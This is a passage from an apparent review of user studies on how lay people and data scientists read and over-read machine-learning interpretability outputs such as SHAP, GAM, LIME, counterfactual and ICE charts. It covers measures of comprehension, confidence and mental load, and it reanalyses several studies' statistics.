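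SUPR-Q, a questionnaire designed for websites, has eight items on usability, trust, appearance and loyalty, and ranks a site against others in a database. It suits interpretability tools less well, because a high trust score could be a warning sign. Many researchers write a single item of their own instead, such as "easy to understand". This saves time, but Rong and colleagues caution that one item can't capture a concept with several parts.

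Ratings show whether people like a tool, which matters because they may not open one they find unpleasant. But ratings don't reliably show which parts of the tool people have understood. Seven users of the fairness dashboard named its graph of relations between features as the most helpful page, but two of the seven couldn't interpret the graph correctly. Five other users said the graph was hard to interpret but got full marks on it.

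### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers can compare readers' confidence with their accuracy by asking how sure they are after each answer. A reader who is 80% sure of every answer but gets only five out of ten right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A reader who is 50% sure of every answer and gets five out of ten right is well calibrated on average, but can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It therefore also helps to check whether readers are more confident in their correct answers.

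Verheyden and colleagues used a rougher method. They converted each person's self-rated understanding (1 to 7) and test score (0 to 12.5 points) to scales from 0 to 1, and subtracted:

gap = (rating − 1)/6 − score/12.5

Someone with a rating of 6 and a score of 5 has a gap of 0.83 − 0.40 = 0.43. The gap can show who is most and least confident within a study, but not how many people are overconfident, because someone who rates their understanding at 6 out of 7 isn't predicting that they will get 83% of the points.

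Self-rated understanding correlated weakly with the test score (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar people said they were with fairness measures (0.51). That familiarity had little relation to the score. This suggests that researchers shouldn't use self-declared expertise as a substitute for a test. None of these people had a technical background, so the result may not apply to data scientists.

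The order of the questions also matters. Rong and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it, so ratings collected before a test are not comparable with ratings collected after it.

### Mental load

The usual questionnaire for mental load is NASA-TLX. People rate how mentally demanding a task was, how physically demanding, how rushed they felt, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they were. The "raw" score is the plain average of the six ratings. Take a data scientist who has just read a set of dependence plots:

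| Item | Rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 |
| Physical demand | 5 |
| Time pressure | 40 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 |
| Effort | 60 |
| Frustration | 35 |
| **Raw score** | **240 ÷ 6 = 40** |

On the performance item, a lower score means a better performance, which is the opposite of what many people expect. If the questionnaire used 100 for a perfect performance and the researcher forgot to reverse it, people who felt they had done better would appear to have a higher load. This person's 30 would become 70, and the raw score would rise to 47.

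This seems to have happened in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), a study of explanations of Bayesian optimisation. This method searches for good settings by trying some, estimating how others would perform and choosing what to try next. Engineers use it to tune machines and machine-learning models. In the study, 213 lay people had up to five attempts per egg to make a perfect soft-boiled egg on a simulated cooking machine with six settings, some of them fixed. Each person cooked three eggs with only the optimiser's recommended settings, then three with an explanation as well. The explanation indicated which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. It was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, and 71 people saw each format.

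| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Mental demand | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Effort | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Felt performance (higher is better) | 37.4 | 54.4 |
| Raw score as published | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Raw score with performance reversed | 49.0 | 42.6 |

Mental demand and effort fell by statistically significant amounts. The published raw score hardly changed, and Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that explanations left overall load unchanged. But their averages match the published ones only if the ratings of felt performance are left unreversed. With those ratings reversed, load falls by more than six points. The error hid most of that fall, though the averages alone don't show whether it is statistically significant.

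Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the eggs without explanations first. The researchers varied the eggs so that people couldn't reuse their settings, but participants could still get better at using the machine. The comparison between formats doesn't have this problem, and it found no measurable difference in load. This doesn't show that the formats are equally demanding, because ratings of mental demand varied so much between people that the study could easily have missed a true difference of five points.

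Participants rated whether they understood the recommendations and the machine, but the study did not test their comprehension. Both ratings rose by a little over half a point on a five-point scale. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success at cooking eggs may have made people feel they understood more. Success doesn't prove understanding either, because an explanation that narrows the range of settings to try can help people who have no idea why it works.

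### Reading time and memory

Load can also be estimated from the chart itself, without asking people how they feel. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) does this for GAM line charts by counting "visual chunks", the pieces that a reader has to take in separately. The method then simplifies the curves, with the goal of making them easier to read but still accurate. According to *Incremental XAI* (2024), the result combines straight-line effects for some features with less curvy lines for others. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* reports that the researchers calibrated the chunks against reading time and also tested how well people remembered the explanations, in two studies with 400 online participants. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) similarly relates properties of a curve, such as its number of peaks and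 dips, to the load that people report.

An earlier series of experiments measured response time, accuracy and how difficult the task felt. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), people took longer with explanations that had more lines, more terms per line, newly defined concepts or repeated variables. The researchers counted response times only for correct answers, so fast wrong answers couldn't make an explanation look easy. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, complexity raised response times and lowered satisfaction but had little effect on accuracy, so it was reasonable to treat the extra time as a burden added by complexity.

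Without that condition, reading time is hard to interpret, because people may spend longer on a plot when it confuses them or when they are checking it carefully. On the fairness dashboard, time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of finding the most disadvantaged group, so a redesign that made people faster might also have made them less likely to find that group.

### What a low load means

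The same ambiguity affects NASA-TLX. A reader who sees the SHAP value of −10 for six credit cards and immediately concludes that the person needs more cards will report almost no effort. Another reader may wonder whether the value supports any such conclusion, look for an ICE curve and report a good deal of effort. The second reader has the higher load and the better reading. A load score can be interpreted only alongside a comprehension score from the same people:

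| | Mostly correct readings | Mostly misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| **Low load** | The output is clear, or the readers already knew the answer | The readers jumped to a conclusion |
| **High load** | The output is readable with effort | The output is confusing |

The dashboard study is the best direct evidence on how mental load relates to understanding, because it measured load, self-rated understanding and tested understanding in the same 70 people. Load correlated at −0.43 with self-rated understanding, so people who found the dashboard more demanding tended to feel they understood less. Load's correlation with the test score was −0.17 and not significant. With 70 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to slightly above zero. Low load may therefore go with somewhat better understanding, but it is a much better sign that people feel they understand.

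Verheyden and colleagues worry that an oversimplified display could lower mental load by discouraging people from checking what they think they know. Their study can't confirm this, since everyone used the same dashboard. An experiment to test it would have to give one group a simpler version of an output and another group a fuller version, then ask both groups questions that can't be answered from that output. If the simpler version lowered mental load and led people to draw more conclusions that go beyond what the output shows, the worry would be justified.

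### Small samples and adapted scales

Researchers often shorten or rescale NASA-TLX, so scores from different studies can't be compared. The data scientist with a raw score of 40 would score 51 on a version that averages only mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, used those four items on a scale from 1 to 5 to compare NeuroViz, their tool for watching a small neural network learn, with six others. Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science explored each tool for five to seven minutes and filled in the questionnaires after using all seven. NeuroViz had the highest SUS score (81) and the lowest load (1.68). TensorFlow Playground, a well-known teaching tool, scored nearly as well on both (78 and 1.75). Netron, which draws diagrams of a network's structure, had the highest load (2.38).

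Comparing one tool with six others makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083, or, equivalently, by multiplying each p-value by six and keeping the threshold at 0.05. Sharma and Rawassizadeh did both, so they corrected twice and reported that none of the differences in mental load were significant. For Netron, the original p-value of 0.0018 is well below 0.0083, but they compared the multiplied value of 0.0107 with 0.0083 and called the difference non-significant. With a single correction, five of the six differences are significant, all except the one with TensorFlow Playground.

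That strengthens the statistical result, but it doesn't make NeuroViz easier to read correctly. The tools cover subjects of varying difficulty, from simple networks to language models. The students had no set tasks and took no comprehension test. Sharma and Rawassizadeh suggest that their tool reduces effort "without sacrificing depth", but the only evidence about depth is how much the students felt they had accomplished.

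*Gamifying XAI* (You and Zhao, 2024) included every kind of measure but was too small to answer its question. Ten non-technical people took a quiz, completed NASA-TLX and gave a set of ratings. Half of them could chat with the data points in a plot, with a language model playing the points as characters, while the others had a written tutorial. The chat group scored 91% on the final quiz and the tutorial group scored 89%. The chat group also reported a lower load, but neither difference was significant. With five people in each group, only a very large effect would have been significant. The quiz was also too easy to separate the groups, since both scored close to full marks.

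## How well do data scientists read their tools, and are they better off with them?

Most of the comprehension tests described so far had lay participants. The two most thorough studies of practitioners, both with Harmanpreet Kaur as first author, used census records with planted errors. The 2020 study examined how well data scientists read GAM and SHAP plots. The 2024 study added a group that worked without ready-made plots, so it also provides some evidence on whether people are better off with them.

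### Finding planted faults

Kaur and colleagues observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each got a notebook with the data, a trained model, a tutorial, and either GAM plots (six people) or SHAP plots (five). Participants answered questions related to six problems. The researchers had put four of these in the data: missing ages filled in as 38, three different names for federal employees, education recorded both in words and as a number, and working hours cut into arbitrary ranges. The other two required judgement more than reading a plot, as participants had to consider whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today and whether 20 misclassified people are enough to show how to improve a model.

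*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021) repeated most of this with ten data scientists at the bank ING. It used credit records instead of census data and planted the spike at 78 months in a feature that describes how long a customer's accounts have been on file.

| Problem | Found it in Kaur and colleagues (of 11) | Found it in Baghele (of 10) |
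|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in with the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category under several names | 1 | 1 |
| Same information in two features | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary ranges | 3 | 1 |
| Old data applied to the present | 10 | Not included |
| Too few errors to learn from | 8 | 4 |

Participants in the 2020 study found an average of 2.6 problems each, calculated from the study's counts (the paper gives 2.5), and well over half of these finds came from the two judgement questions. The 11 participants noticed the four planted faults only 11 times out of a possible 44. The marking was lenient, with any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing earning credit. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

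The ING staff did much better on the spike and no better on the rest. One possible reason is that people can easily explain a jump at age 38 with a story about mid-career workers, but have no such story for accounts that are 78 months old. Participants who noticed the jump didn't always follow it up. One called it "interesting" and then gave the top confidence rating, both for understanding the plot and for finding it reasonable. Another wanted to remove the records around the spike and estimate the model again, which is the kind of check the plot is meant to prompt.

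A data scientist could miss a fault without misreading the plot, for example by reading the three bars for federal employees correctly but not thinking about why there were three. These counts therefore measure how well people use the plots to find faults. The survey that followed gives better evidence of how well people read the plots.

### Describing the score axis

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, recruited through the company's mailing lists and social media. Each person saw either GAM or SHAP plots of the same census data. About half of each group saw the normal plots, and the rest saw plots with the feature names rearranged. The survey took about 44 minutes, and a tutorial was available throughout. Near the end, participants had to describe what each axis represented. One axis of every plot shows a score, such as a SHAP value.

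| Description of the score axis | Chart of a single case | GAM curve or dependence plot | Whole-model chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

The bottom row is stronger evidence than the tiny figures in the top row, which people tend to remember more. Someone who describes an axis by repeating its label, "SHAP value", may not understand it, or may just be tired after 40 minutes of questions. But the people in the bottom row stated something false. Many of them thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. A reader who mistakes a SHAP value for a prediction misses that it is relative to the average, which makes everything they conclude from the plot suspect.

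It is also unclear how many answers the percentages are based on. No whole number of people out of 197 comes to 1.9%, so Kaur and colleagues must have left some answers out of the calculation. This hardly affects the finding that about half of the descriptions were wrong, but it means the 1.9% could represent one or two people.

When asked how they would use the plots at work, some participants also listed things that no interpretability tool could do at the time, such as automatically checking a dataset for societal bias. The ING data scientists had more realistic expectations. When Baghele gave them a list of 11 capabilities, they most often chose the six that the tools had.

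### GAMs against SHAP

People with GAM plots answered more of the survey's four multiple-choice questions correctly than people with SHAP plots. They were also more confident that they understood the plots and reported lower mental load on NASA-TLX. Kaur and colleagues conclude that explanations based on GAMs are easier to understand.

At least two other differences could have affected the comparison. The SHAP plots described a different model, made of many decision trees, because SHAP's software was too slow on the GAM. The charts of single cases also differed, since InterpretML draws bars, while the SHAP package drew a "force plot", which lays all the contributions end to end along one line. One of the 11 people in the observation complained about having to compare lengths on it: "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" Collaris, Liang and Willemsen later compared chart designs in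 two experiments with 546 participants. Bar charts and waterfall plots worked equally well, and force plots seemed to work worse, whatever the participants' skills and experience. If the same holds for data scientists, part of SHAP's disadvantage in the survey came from a chart design that is easy to replace.

Some practitioners could also realistically choose a GAM from the start. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners in which 18 used models that are interpretable by design, including nine who used only such models.

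### Willingness to deploy the model

About two thirds of the 197 participants leaned towards deploying the model, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave low ratings. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, so they were paying some attention to what the charts showed. But the rearrangement did not measurably change their deployment ratings, and few people in any group wrote down a suspicion. One person with a rearranged SHAP chart went through the features of a high earner and concluded that the result "makes actual sense".

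The sceptics had good reasons. One asked "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?", and another refused to consider deployment without a test score or confidence interval. Kaur and colleagues found that people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings.

The paper overstates how much experience matters. It describes experience as "strongly negatively correlated" with confidence in the explanations (r = −0.17) and in the model (r = −0.27), but both correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that experience shares only 3% of its variation with the first measure and 7% with the second. Knowing how long someone has worked with machine learning is therefore almost no help in predicting how much they will trust an explanation. The evidence for the smaller correlation is also weaker than the paper states. With 197 people, a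 correlation of −0.17 has a p-value of about 0.02 in an ordinary two-sided test, not below 0.01.

Data scientists' eagerness to deploy a model also varies. At ING, the average rating for deployment was only 2.85 out of 7. Participants there gave reasons such as low accuracy, missing information about correlated features and trouble understanding the explanations, and several wanted to ask colleagues on the business side first. They build credit models for a bank, so they have more reason to be careful with one than people who receive a gift card for completing a survey about the census.

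### A comparison with people who had no ready-made plots

Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) randomly divided 119 practitioners into five groups. All worked on the census data, again with the missing ages filled in as 38 and education recorded twice, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

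The control group got a notebook with a trained model but no built-in explanations. Two groups got static plots, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two groups got interactive dashboards that let users filter the data, edit a person's features and look for counterfactuals. One group used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with the same model and SHAP values as the static SHAP group.

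| | Control | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the five questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Effort (NASA-TLX, 1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints opened (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The control group did best, getting about three questions out of five right, while each group with tools got about two. Kaur and colleagues describe practitioners as "17% less accurate" with the tools, where 17 is the gap in percentage points. Relative to the control group's 59.2%, the groups with tools got 25% to 31% fewer answers right, so the wording makes the effect sound smaller than it was.

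People with dashboards were no more accurate than people with static plots and spent no longer on the questions, but they reported much more effort. The researchers had expected the dashboards to help, because exploring a model should encourage people to think about it. One What-If Tool user praised the notebook but called the tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". The static plots had the opposite problem, in that their users found them easy and felt they had understood everything quickly.

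### Settling for a plausible answer

Kaur and colleagues explain these results with bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's theory that people reason as well as their limited time, information and attention allow. People usually "satisfice", taking the first option that seems good enough rather than weighing them all. This often works well, but it fails when the rule of thumb behind the choice is wrong for the situation. A data scientist who sees a plot that seems clear at a glance may settle for that reading before checking anything.

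To detect this, the researchers wrote five kinds of answer for every question. In one question, participants saw a person's features and had to say what the model had predicted and why. The groups with tools also saw a chart of the features' contributions.

| Kind of answer | Option |
|---|---|
| Accurate | High income, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones |
| Plausible and accurate | High income, because the person's values are ones with a positive influence in the plots |
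| Visually plausible but wrong | Low income, because the intercept is strongly negative |
| Plausible from general knowledge but wrong | Low income, because the person has never married |
| Inaccurate | Low income, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones |

The intercept (the fixed starting number) has a prominent bar on the chart, so people who only glance at the chart are drawn to it. People who answer from what they already believe about income are drawn to the option about marriage. If people with tools satisfice, they should choose these plausible options more often than the control group does.

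They did. Plausible answers made up 39% of the control group's choices and between 55% and 65% of the other groups'. But three of the five options were plausible, so someone who picked answers at random would choose a plausible one 60% of the time. Two of the five counted as correct, so random picking would also score 40%, which is close to what every group with a tool achieved. The published counts and accuracy scores together give a fuller breakdown:

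| Answer chosen | Random picking | Control | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 55% | 33% | 26% | 25% | 18% |
| Plausible and accurate | 20% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 16% | 23% |
| Plausible but wrong (two options) | 40% | 35% | 46% | 38% | 45% | 42% |
| Inaccurate | 20% | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% |

The What-If Tool column nearly matches the column for random picking, and the SHAP and Explanation Dashboard columns are not measurably different from it either. Only the people with GAM plots clearly did something other than guess. They chose the accurate answer more often than chance, avoided the inaccurate one, and made most of their extra mistakes on plausible options, as the theory predicts. The SHAP group made 21 more mistakes than the control group, and 17 of those were on the inaccurate option, which should not attract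 anyone looking for an answer that seems good enough.

This weakens the satisficing explanation more than the finding itself. The control group did answer better, but the answers fit satisficing well only for the GAM plots. With SHAP and the dashboards, people may have been confused, or some may not have been trying. Dashboard users opened more than three out of five hints, which is evidence against pure carelessness because someone clicking at random has no reason to do that.

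The difference between plausible and inaccurate options is also less clear than the labels make it seem. In the example above, a person who tries to add up the bars but gets the sum wrong will choose the "inaccurate" option. The researchers wrote the tempting answers using the rules of thumb that came up most often in pilot studies, and a different set of answers could have produced a different pattern of mistakes.

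### How much the experiment can show

The study had only 22 to 25 people per group, but the difference between the control and SHAP groups was large enough to detect, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 26 percentage points. The sample was too small to compare the tools with one another. Even if GAM plots were ten points better than a dashboard, or somewhat worse, the study would probably have found no significant difference.

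A more serious problem is that the control group could also get explanations. To stop people in that group from giving up, Kaur and colleagues gave them hints that led to feature importances and to the numbers behind a partial dependence plot. For the question about the person's predicted income, the hint contained the same kind of chart that the other groups saw from the start. The control group opened an average of three hints each. So the experiment compared people who received the plots at once with people who had to ask for them, look for them or write code to make them.

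Hints alone can't explain the control group's lead, because dashboard users opened just as many hints and still scored about 41%. The control group also wrote far more code and read more documentation. The most natural interpretation is that they did better because they had to work out what they needed. If so, the result is a reason to be careful about giving people finished plots, but it doesn't show that the information in the plots is harmful.

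The difference in time is even harder to interpret. The clock ran only while people were on the five questions. Someone with ready-made plots could look at them beforehand or read off an answer immediately, while someone in the control group might have to find a library, write the code and fix it with the question open. The control group's times also varied widely, averaging just under 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 17. The researchers acknowledge that time was hard to measure, and the fivefold difference shouldn't be taken as a fivefold difference in thinking.

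All the participants also worked with the same dataset, on a subject people have strong opinions about. Several admitted to relying on these opinions. One said that income obviously rises with age, occupation and working hours, and that they could guess the answers without looking at the feature importances. People would have fewer such beliefs about an unfamiliar industrial process, so they might find the plots more useful or at least give them more attention.

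Finally, the participants came from places such as Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and they rated their own experience. This can be unreliable, as Kaur's group found in a later study, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first recruited on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI literacy. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI to get through the tasks. The researchers discarded them and recruited again through university newsletters, professional channels and personal contacts.

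The 2024 experiment may have had fewer such people, because one of its questions dates it to 2022, when chatbots were much less common. Random assignment would also have spread unqualified participants evenly across the groups. But it can't prevent bias from people dropping out afterwards. If the least committed people in the control group quit when they saw how much work was involved, the rest would look better than the other groups for reasons unrelated to the plots. The finished groups were similar in size, but Kaur and colleagues don't report how many people started in each.

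### Does confidence help or hurt?

The two studies' findings on confidence seem to contradict each other. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident in their understanding read the plots more accurately (r = 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (r = −0.25). The 2024 researchers suggest that doubt and lower usability may help understanding.

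Both correlations pool groups that differed in confidence and accuracy. The control group in 2024 was less confident and more accurate than the others, which would produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group. In 2020, the people with GAM plots were both more confident and more accurate than those with SHAP plots, which pushes the correlation up. A data scientist's confidence could therefore be a useful sign of accuracy among people with the same tool but misleading when comparing people with different tools. Calculating the correlations separately for each group would settle this.

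### Newer evidence from practitioners

Naqvi and colleagues studied 23 data scientists, who explored data on the passengers of the *Titanic* with SHAP plots and then answered ten questions. The participants scored far better than the SHAP group in the 2024 experiment. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The questions and data were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The participants had also passed a stricter screening, and a researcher watched them by video for over an hour while they thought aloud. People who are qualified and paying attention can evidently answer most questions about SHAP plots correctly, at least questions of this kind.

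Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to reading the plots more thoroughly than the experts, who tended to skim. With 11 novices and 12 experts, a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that novices read better. The result is still consistent with the weak effects of experience in Kaur's studies. In the 2024 experiment, people who had spent more hours with interpretability tools were less likely to fall for the visually tempting answers, but experience explained little of the variation and didn't stop people from choosing other plausible answers.

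Experience may help even less with unfamiliar displays. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how several features jointly affect a prediction. Its test users were all experienced in machine learning and already knew SHAP. They quickly understood the view for one feature, but all struggled with the view of interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. This is unfortunate because interactions make ordinary dependence plots misleading.

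In the least encouraging test, from Weber's *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), fourteen computer science students and seven professionals examined a model of Californian house prices using SHAP and LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case with a simpler model. Weber had altered the incomes in a quarter of the records for expensive houses and swapped the names of longitude and the number of households. As a result, latitude was an important feature but longitude seemed not to matter, which makes no sense for a location. Only two people found either fault with SHAP, and only one did with LIME. Participants still had a positive impression of both methods and felt they understood the model. Most of them were students, so the test is better evidence about beginners than about working data scientists.

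### When tools do expose faults

Whether a tool helps in debugging depends a great deal on the fault. The best case for the tools is the spike at ING, which nine of ten data scientists noticed. On a plot, the spike appears as a jump in a smooth curve, but an accuracy score would not show it. Duplicate category names and redundant features are harder to spot because their bars look ordinary, and a reader has to know that those bars shouldn't be there.

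How much people get from these tools also seems to depend on whether they are looking for something. One of the 11 people in the 2020 observation said that "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" what the tool shows. The experts Naqvi and colleagues watched formed hypotheses early and used SHAP selectively to check them, while novices let the plots guide their exploration. In an earlier survey of 17 people, Weber found that half of the experienced developers saw some benefit for finding faults, while the less experienced ones were unsure or sceptical. Weber suspects that such tools mostly confirm what experienced people already think. That can help a data scientist check a suspected problem with missing values in seconds, but it won't reveal a problem that nobody suspects.

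None of these studies had a comparison group without tools, so they can't show that people would have missed the same faults otherwise. A data scientist might have found the 78s just as easily in a table of the most common values.

Many practitioners do without interpretability tools. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations. None of the organisations reported using explainability algorithms for its recommendations. When something went wrong, engineers mostly picked a few users and checked by hand what the system had done for them. One team praised its own visual tools for helping editors "spot inappropriate pairings" of articles. Those tools display the recommendations, so editors can judge them without knowing about feature importance.

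### When two methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used feature importance methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

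For 21 of the 25 practitioners interviewed, the most critical information from these methods was which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. Most also cared about the order of those features (18) and whether each one counted for or against the prediction (19). Almost none compared the actual numbers. All but one thought numbers from different methods weren't comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a simple model while SHAP values add up to the prediction.

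Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures of disagreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

Rank agreement is stricter because it counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. SHAP's top two features for the refused loan applicant are balance and income, in that order. If another method lists income first and balance second, feature agreement is 2/2 = 1 but rank agreement is 0.

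In an online study, the researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanations from different methods agree more.

But some of these disagreements are misreadings. The practitioners were right that the numbers aren't comparable, but for the same reason the signs aren't either, and most of them compared the signs. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement". The refused applicant's balance, for example, has a SHAP value of −17 because it lowers her score relative to the average. If LIME fits a straight line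 to the scores of similar applicants with slightly different balances, the coefficient for balance will be positive, because more money would raise her score. Both explanations are correct, and a data scientist who thinks one must be wrong will either discard a true statement or lose trust in a sound model. A training method that rewarded matching signs would penalise the bank's model for behaving sensibly.

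Managers and clients often see only one list of important features, so they don't have to deal with disagreement between lists, but they may rely even more on the one they see. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recounts fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a company's data science team. When the developers presented a model, the project managers immediately decided it was "useful" based entirely on its list of important features. When some of the features seemed odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math" and don't approach data as people do. That answer meant no list could count against the model, because even unexpected features made it look clever.

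## Why do readers conclude more than the output says?

People can read everything on a plot correctly and still draw a conclusion that it can't support. This is different from misreading the plot, as a data scientist does by mistaking a SHAP value for a prediction. Researchers have several explanations for these unsupported conclusions, and the explanations lead to different remedies. Most of the evidence comes from lay people, mainly students and paid online participants, so it is better at showing how these errors arise than how often practitioners make them.

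### Easy to read, easy to over-read

*Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 British crowd workers on outputs from a model that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. For about half of them, the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. For the rest, it was a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the features. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to verify every output, so unfaithful outputs can't explain the workers' wrong answers.

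Each participant saw four kinds of output: a bar chart of each feature's importance to the whole model, a counterfactual explanation, the model itself, and a "decision surface", which maps how one person's prediction changes with two features. For each output, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". They could check one statement against the output but not the other. For example, one statement they could not check against the bar chart was that a higher BMI and age would increase the predicted risk. The bars show how much each feature matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

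| Output | Right on the answerable statement | Right on the unanswerable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, so for three of the four outputs, people did worse than chance at recognising unanswerable statements. They chose "cannot infer" for just over a quarter of the unanswerable statements and about a fifth of the answerable ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

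Xuan and colleagues conclude that outputs are more misleading when they are easier to understand. The decision surface and the bar chart fit this pattern because people rated them easiest and did worst on the unanswerable statements about them. But only the counterfactual differed significantly from the other outputs on those statements. People rated the model itself as by far the hardest to understand, yet they over-read it almost as often as the decision surface. People who did well on the answerable statements did no worse than others on the unanswerable ones. The study is therefore strong evidence that understanding an output doesn't protect people from over-reading it, but weaker evidence that ease of reading causes over-reading.

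The statements themselves may have caused some of the differences. Many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes, so they could have called the statement about the bar chart true without looking at the chart. The decision surface and the counterfactual allow a fairer comparison because, for the decision tree, both came with the same unanswerable statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors. People recognised that the statement was unanswerable more often with the counterfactual, which they also rated as the least detailed of the four outputs. Readers may be more likely to notice that information is missing when an output looks incomplete.

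Participants were also overconfident, especially about the unanswerable statements. On the answerable statements they were 72% confident on average and got 64% right. On the unanswerable ones they were 67% confident and got just over a quarter right. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who over-read the output were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. The least confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, which suggests that this difference did not arise mainly because unsure people chose it as a safe option.

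### What readers fill in

Multiple-choice answers don't show how people reached their conclusions. In the 2026 interviews, Xuan and colleagues asked nine lay people to explain each of their answers about a credit applicant. The participants rarely said that the information was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the output worked and reasoned from it.

| Output | What people wanted to know | What they assumed | People (of 9) |
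|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Would raising a feature help? | The sign shows which way to change it | 4 |
| SHAP values | What should the applicant change? | The signs show which changes would help | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | The ones that have to change | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Did a feature help or hurt the score? | If it has to go up, it must have hurt | 4 |
| ICE curves | Which features mattered most? | Those with the steepest or most striking curves | 9 |
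| ICE curves | Did a feature help or hurt the score? | Its position on the curve shows this | 6 |
| ICE curves | What about other applicants? | The same trends apply to them | 9 |

Preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) also suggest that people make the first assumption, wrongly thinking that SHAP-style explanations show them how to get a different outcome.

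These assumptions are reasonable and often give the right answer. In the bank example, the refused applicant's balance has the largest SHAP value, the counterfactual increases it, and her ICE curve rises with the balance. A reader who assumed that counterfactuals and steep curves reveal the most important feature would be right both times.

Suppose a second applicant has SHAP values of −4 for age, −6 for income and 0 for balance, which gives her a score of 45. If her balance is on a steep part of the curve, the smallest change that gets her a loan may again be a larger balance. The counterfactual and the ICE curve would then both point to balance, even though it contributed nothing to her below-average score. One interviewee said that a feature "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". But steepness shows how much changing a feature would change the score, not how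 much its current value moved the score from the average.

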